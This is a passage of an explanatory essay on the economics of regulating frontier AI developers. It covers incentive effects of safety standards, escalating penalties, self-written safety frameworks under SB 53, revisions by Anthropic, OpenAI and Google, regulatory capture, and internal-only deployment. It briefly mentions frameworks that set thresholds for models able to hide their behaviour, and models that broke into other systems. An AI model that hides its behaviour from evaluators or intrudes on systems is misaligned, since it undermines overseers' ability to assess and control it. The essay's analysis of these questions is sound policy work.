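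If the regulator fixes the standard for three years, revealing what it can do earns the developer $45 million and later costs it $40 million, so the developer still comes out ahead. A developer that finds the method just before a review would still wait until after the review to reveal it. British regulators have usually set utility price caps for about five years at a time, which gives companies a similar reason to reveal savings.

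An AI safety standard can become outdated within three years. OpenAI wrote most of its Preparedness Framework, its main safety document, in December 2023, and by August 2026 the company had concluded that it no longer fitted the systems it was building. If an outdated standard raised the yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe by just 0.1 percentage points, it would add $50 million a year in expected harm. A regulator could limit this harm by keeping the standard fixed for familiar tests while retaining the power to add tests for new dangers at any time.

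The regulator could also base each developer's standard on its rivals' results, an idea the economist Andrei Shleifer set out in 1985. A developer's good results would then raise only its competitors' standards. With five developers, however, they might quietly agree to do no more than the minimum.

### Penalties that depend on a developer's record

Although the ratchet effect leaves firms worse off for having a good record, a regulator can also use a firm's bad record to make weak penalties more effective. Winston Harrington proposed this in 1988 to explain why most American polluters seemed to comply even though regulators seldom fined them.

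Suppose a developer gains $10 million a year by skimping on safety, the regulator can fine it at most $8 million, and audits are always accurate. Even yearly audits would then fail to deter skimping. The regulator instead sorts developers into a trusted group, which it audits one year in four, and a watched group, which it audits every year. A trusted developer that fails an audit moves to the watched group. After each year there without skimping, it has a 50% chance of returning to the trusted group.

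In the watched group, being careful costs $2 million more than skimping and paying the fine. The developer is careful anyway because it wants to return to the trusted group, where skimping costs an average of only $2 million a year in fines. It skimps for about four years and is then careful for about two. The regulator gets careful work a third of the time and audits once every two years on average. This still leaves a lot of risk, so a legislature that can raise the fine should do that first.

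*Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), by Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer, examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency treats repeat offenders. The agency designates some of them as high-priority violators, which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. In a simulation using a model fitted to industrial plants' investment and enforcement records, removing this escalation while holding fines constant raised the damage from pollution by 164%.

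For repeat violations, New York and Illinois raise only the maximum fine, from $1 million to $3 million. With the audit quality assumed earlier, a $3 million fine adds $1.5 million to the expected cost of skimping on safety, far less than a $10 million gain from doing so. More frequent audits or a resident inspector for the developer's next two models would probably be a stronger deterrent.

Escalation must also allow for false alarms. If careful developers fail 10% of yearly audits, about 41% will fail at least once in five years. A regulator could wait to escalate until a developer fails two audits out of three. If errors are independent, this would flag 65% of developers that skimp and only 3% of careful ones.

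### Standards that developers write for themselves

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework and commits a violation if it breaks it. Critics can argue that this encourages weak or vague promises:

1. Breaking a promise costs the developer money and reputation.
2. A vague or modest promise is harder to break, and a breach of it is harder to prove.
3. A strict promise earns the developer little in return.
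4. The developer can rewrite its promises.
5. Over time, it will therefore promise less, or less clearly.

Suppose a developer can promise either "four weeks of testing" or "appropriate testing". Competitors sometimes force it to hurry, so the state would prove a breach of the precise promise in 30% of years and of the vague one in 5%. If each breach costs $20 million in fines and lost business, the precise promise costs an average of $5 million more a year. The developer will choose it only if its clarity is worth at least that much to the developer.

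Public comparison can give developers more reason to write clear safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, which lets legislators and job applicants see which ones set real thresholds. That weakens the third premise only to the extent that developers care what those readers think.

Setting minimum contents by law weakens the second premise. SB 53 requires developers to cover ten topics, so a developer can't leave out security, for example, but it can still write something vague about each topic. A legislature could require specific numbers, such as days of testing, though developers might then game them.

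Audits of adequacy address the argument most directly, because an assessor can fail a developer for promising too little. The FRONTIER Act would require these audits only for the very largest developers. The fourth premise is weaker in California than it sounds, because a developer there must publish a reason for any material change, although the reason doesn't have to convince anyone.

Companies have also found a simpler way to limit their legal exposure by writing two documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for its duties in California and Europe, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its practices, some of which go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Separating the documents probably keeps voluntary promises from being subject to SB 53's fines. It may also make companies more willing to promise things the law doesn't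 require, so the effect on safety is hard to predict.

### What three companies changed

Anthropic has revised its safety framework eight times since September 2023. The newest public version found, 3.4, is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. Some early changes removed promises that outsiders could easily have checked. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and dropped a requirement to spend 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its change log that its most recent evaluations then had finished three days late. It said the shorter interval had rushed its testers, which is plausible, but the longer one was also easier to meet.

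The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and turned some expensive safeguards, including security against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old promise had an escape clause. At first it covered only extreme emergencies, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe, but the second version extended it to any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

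Anthropic's reasons included an incentive problem much like the ratchet effect. The company decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a crossing could trigger costly safeguards or a pause, so it stood to gain by not declaring that a threshold had been crossed. A strict promise can therefore make a developer's assessments less honest when the developer judges whether the promise applies.

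In exchange, Anthropic added a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some internal models and explains why the company decided to proceed. It also set public safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 it reached one of these goals almost three months early, with an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see the extra transparency as substantial compensation. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Still, the company sets its own goals and judges most of its own progress.

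OpenAI's record is mixed as well. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) linked test results to safeguards more clearly than before and gave more attention to models misbehaving inside the company. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published at the same time, objected that the framework mostly didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 had apparently not appeared by early December.

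On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. This is evidence that a company will sometimes declare a threshold crossed under its own rules even when that is against its interests, though the Hugging Face breach had already made it difficult to deny what such models could do.

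Google made its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) stricter in version 3.1, adding earlier warning thresholds for biological and similar weapons and for models that can hide their behaviour, and raising the recommended security for several kinds of dangerous model. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September. However, the framework lets the company choose specific safeguards after a model reaches a threshold, which leaves an auditor less to check in advance.

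These revisions best fit the argument in the case of the most demanding promises, which became looser or more conditional, especially at Anthropic. But Google tightened its framework and all three companies added procedures, so the revisions don't show a steady decline. They also don't show that legal enforcement weakens promises. Anthropic had already loosened some promises in 2024, before SB 53 became law. It made its largest change less than two months after the law took effect in January 2026, but attributed that change mainly to competition.

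### Promises that depend on rivals

All three frameworks take rivals into account. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that clause. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google may judge that a release adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards.

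Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and promises to do more in certain circumstances. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match their protection or delay. If one competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model.

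To apply these clauses, a company has to know how careful its rivals are, which outsiders can't see. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. The default standard therefore matters a great deal, because it applies whenever evidence is missing. That default is strict if the policy loosens only when rivals are careless, and looser if the policy tightens only when rivals are careful.

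Even with good information, developers will keep conditional promises only if breaking them isn't too profitable. In the earlier example of a leading developer, care saved the owners an expected $3 billion, but testing while a rival rushed ahead cost them $6 billion. If both developers are careful, neither falls behind, and each keeps the $3 billion benefit. If a developer could gain only $2 billion by rushing while its rival was careful, it would rather stay careful. Both can then keep their promises, although both may rush if neither trusts the other. If rushing would instead gain it $5 billion, each will rush whatever the other does, and only a rule that binds both can stop them.

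The companies increasingly ask for rules of that kind. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (People Matters) reports a post in which OpenAI's leaders called for common standards so that careful developers would not lose out. They said that pausing the company's most capable models in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's chief executive sets out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Private agreements are legally riskier. InfoCom reports that by September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for weeks, but that lawyers warned such coordination could count as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei suggested an exemption from competition law, which OpenAI's policy chief thought unnecessary.

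### When a weak safety floor backfires

Companies can also respond to a rule by leaving safety work to one another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a generalist company that builds an AI model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share revenue, the generalist invests in safety, and the specialist adds more if it wants to or the rule requires it.

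Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in $100 million, which the two companies share equally. Adding an amount x of safety costs whichever company does it $100 million × x². The model's formulas then give these results:

| Minimum safety level | Generalist's contribution | Safety of final product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | $18.8 million | $18.8 million |
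| 0.38 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | $19.0 million | $4.6 million |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | $24.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 0.50 for the generalist, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | $25.0 million | $25.0 million |

Without a rule, the specialist would stop at a safety level of 0.25 if the generalist contributed nothing, so the generalist contributes. A floor of 0.38 forces the specialist to do more, and the generalist then earns more by contributing nothing. The final product is 24% less safe than it was without regulation. A floor below 0.375 has no effect here because the generalist still earns more by contributing.

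Laufer and colleagues prove that in their basic model, whenever the two companies share revenue, some weak minimum requirement on the specialist lowers safety. In a numerical example with one generalist and three specialists, such a requirement lowered safety in two of the three fields. Setting the minimum at or above the safety level reached without regulation prevents this. Regulating both companies can raise safety further, because each knows that the other can't leave it to do all the work. Both companies may also earn more, which could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

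The result is a warning about laws that cover only hospitals, banks or other businesses that adapt models, but SB 53 and similar laws mainly regulate the generalist. A weak rule also backfires only if the generalist invests in safety voluntarily because customers pay for it. Customers pay little for protection against biological weapons, so there is less voluntary effort for a weak rule to displace. In Tsoy's model of competing firms, weak rules never reduced total safety, which is another reason not to expect them to backfire everywhere.

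### Capture

Companies may also ask for regulation because they expect to shape it. **Regulatory capture** occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, or the most powerful companies in it. According to InfoCom, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, has argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading developers stay ahead by letting them set the rules for everyone else.

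Gomez's concern has some economic basis. A fixed compliance cost of $15 million is 0.75% of annual revenue for a developer with $2 billion in revenue, but 3% for one with $500 million. A rule can therefore protect large developers from competition even if it makes them spend more on safety. Revenue thresholds like California's reduce this advantage by exempting smaller companies from the heavier duties. Gomez's company would also benefit from lighter rules, so his motives need as much scrutiny as those of the large developers.

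Regulatory capture can develop slowly without bribery. Regulators depend on developers for information, and both hire from the same small group of experts. An official who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be lenient with it. Among the contributors to the Carnegie guide that Ziosi helped write, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread expertise and prove nothing about anyone's judgment.

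Separate regulators in California, New York and Illinois make capture harder, because a developer has to win over all three and a lenient one may look bad beside the others. A single federal regulator would remove that safeguard but would also stop states from weakening their rules to attract companies.

### Leaving the rule's reach

Companies move in response to regulation. In 2002 the economist Michael Greenstone studied American counties that faced stricter rules because their air was too polluted. Over 15 years, polluting industries in those counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to the same industries elsewhere. Some of those jobs may have moved to counties with lighter rules, so the net national loss may have been smaller.

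AI developers can train models almost anywhere, so they can easily avoid rules based on where their offices or computers are. Rules that cover anyone who sells in a market are harder to escape, because a developer would have to give up its customers there. It can still withhold a particular model from that market while selling older ones.

A developer can also stop selling a model and use it only inside the company. Suppose releasing a model would earn $300 million, compliance would cost $40 million, and using the model privately to speed up the developer's research would be worth $270 million. If the rule applies only to released models, the developer gains $10 million more by keeping the model private. The public then learns less about a model that the developer may be using to build its successors.

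Google's framework, for example, leaves this gap. For models that could help people carry out attacks, it requires safeguards against misuse before external release but not for internal use. It does require protection for high-risk internal use of models that can greatly speed up AI research. Treating internal use more leniently makes sense for dangers such as biological weapons, which a company's staff are less likely than the public to want, but it makes less sense for models that might break into other systems, as OpenAI's did before their release.

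A rule that applies once a model reaches a certain capability or its training uses a certain amount of computing power leaves developers less reason to keep the model private. SB 53 partly does this by requiring confidential summaries of internal risks. The FRONTIER Act would go further, because its emergency powers cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release.
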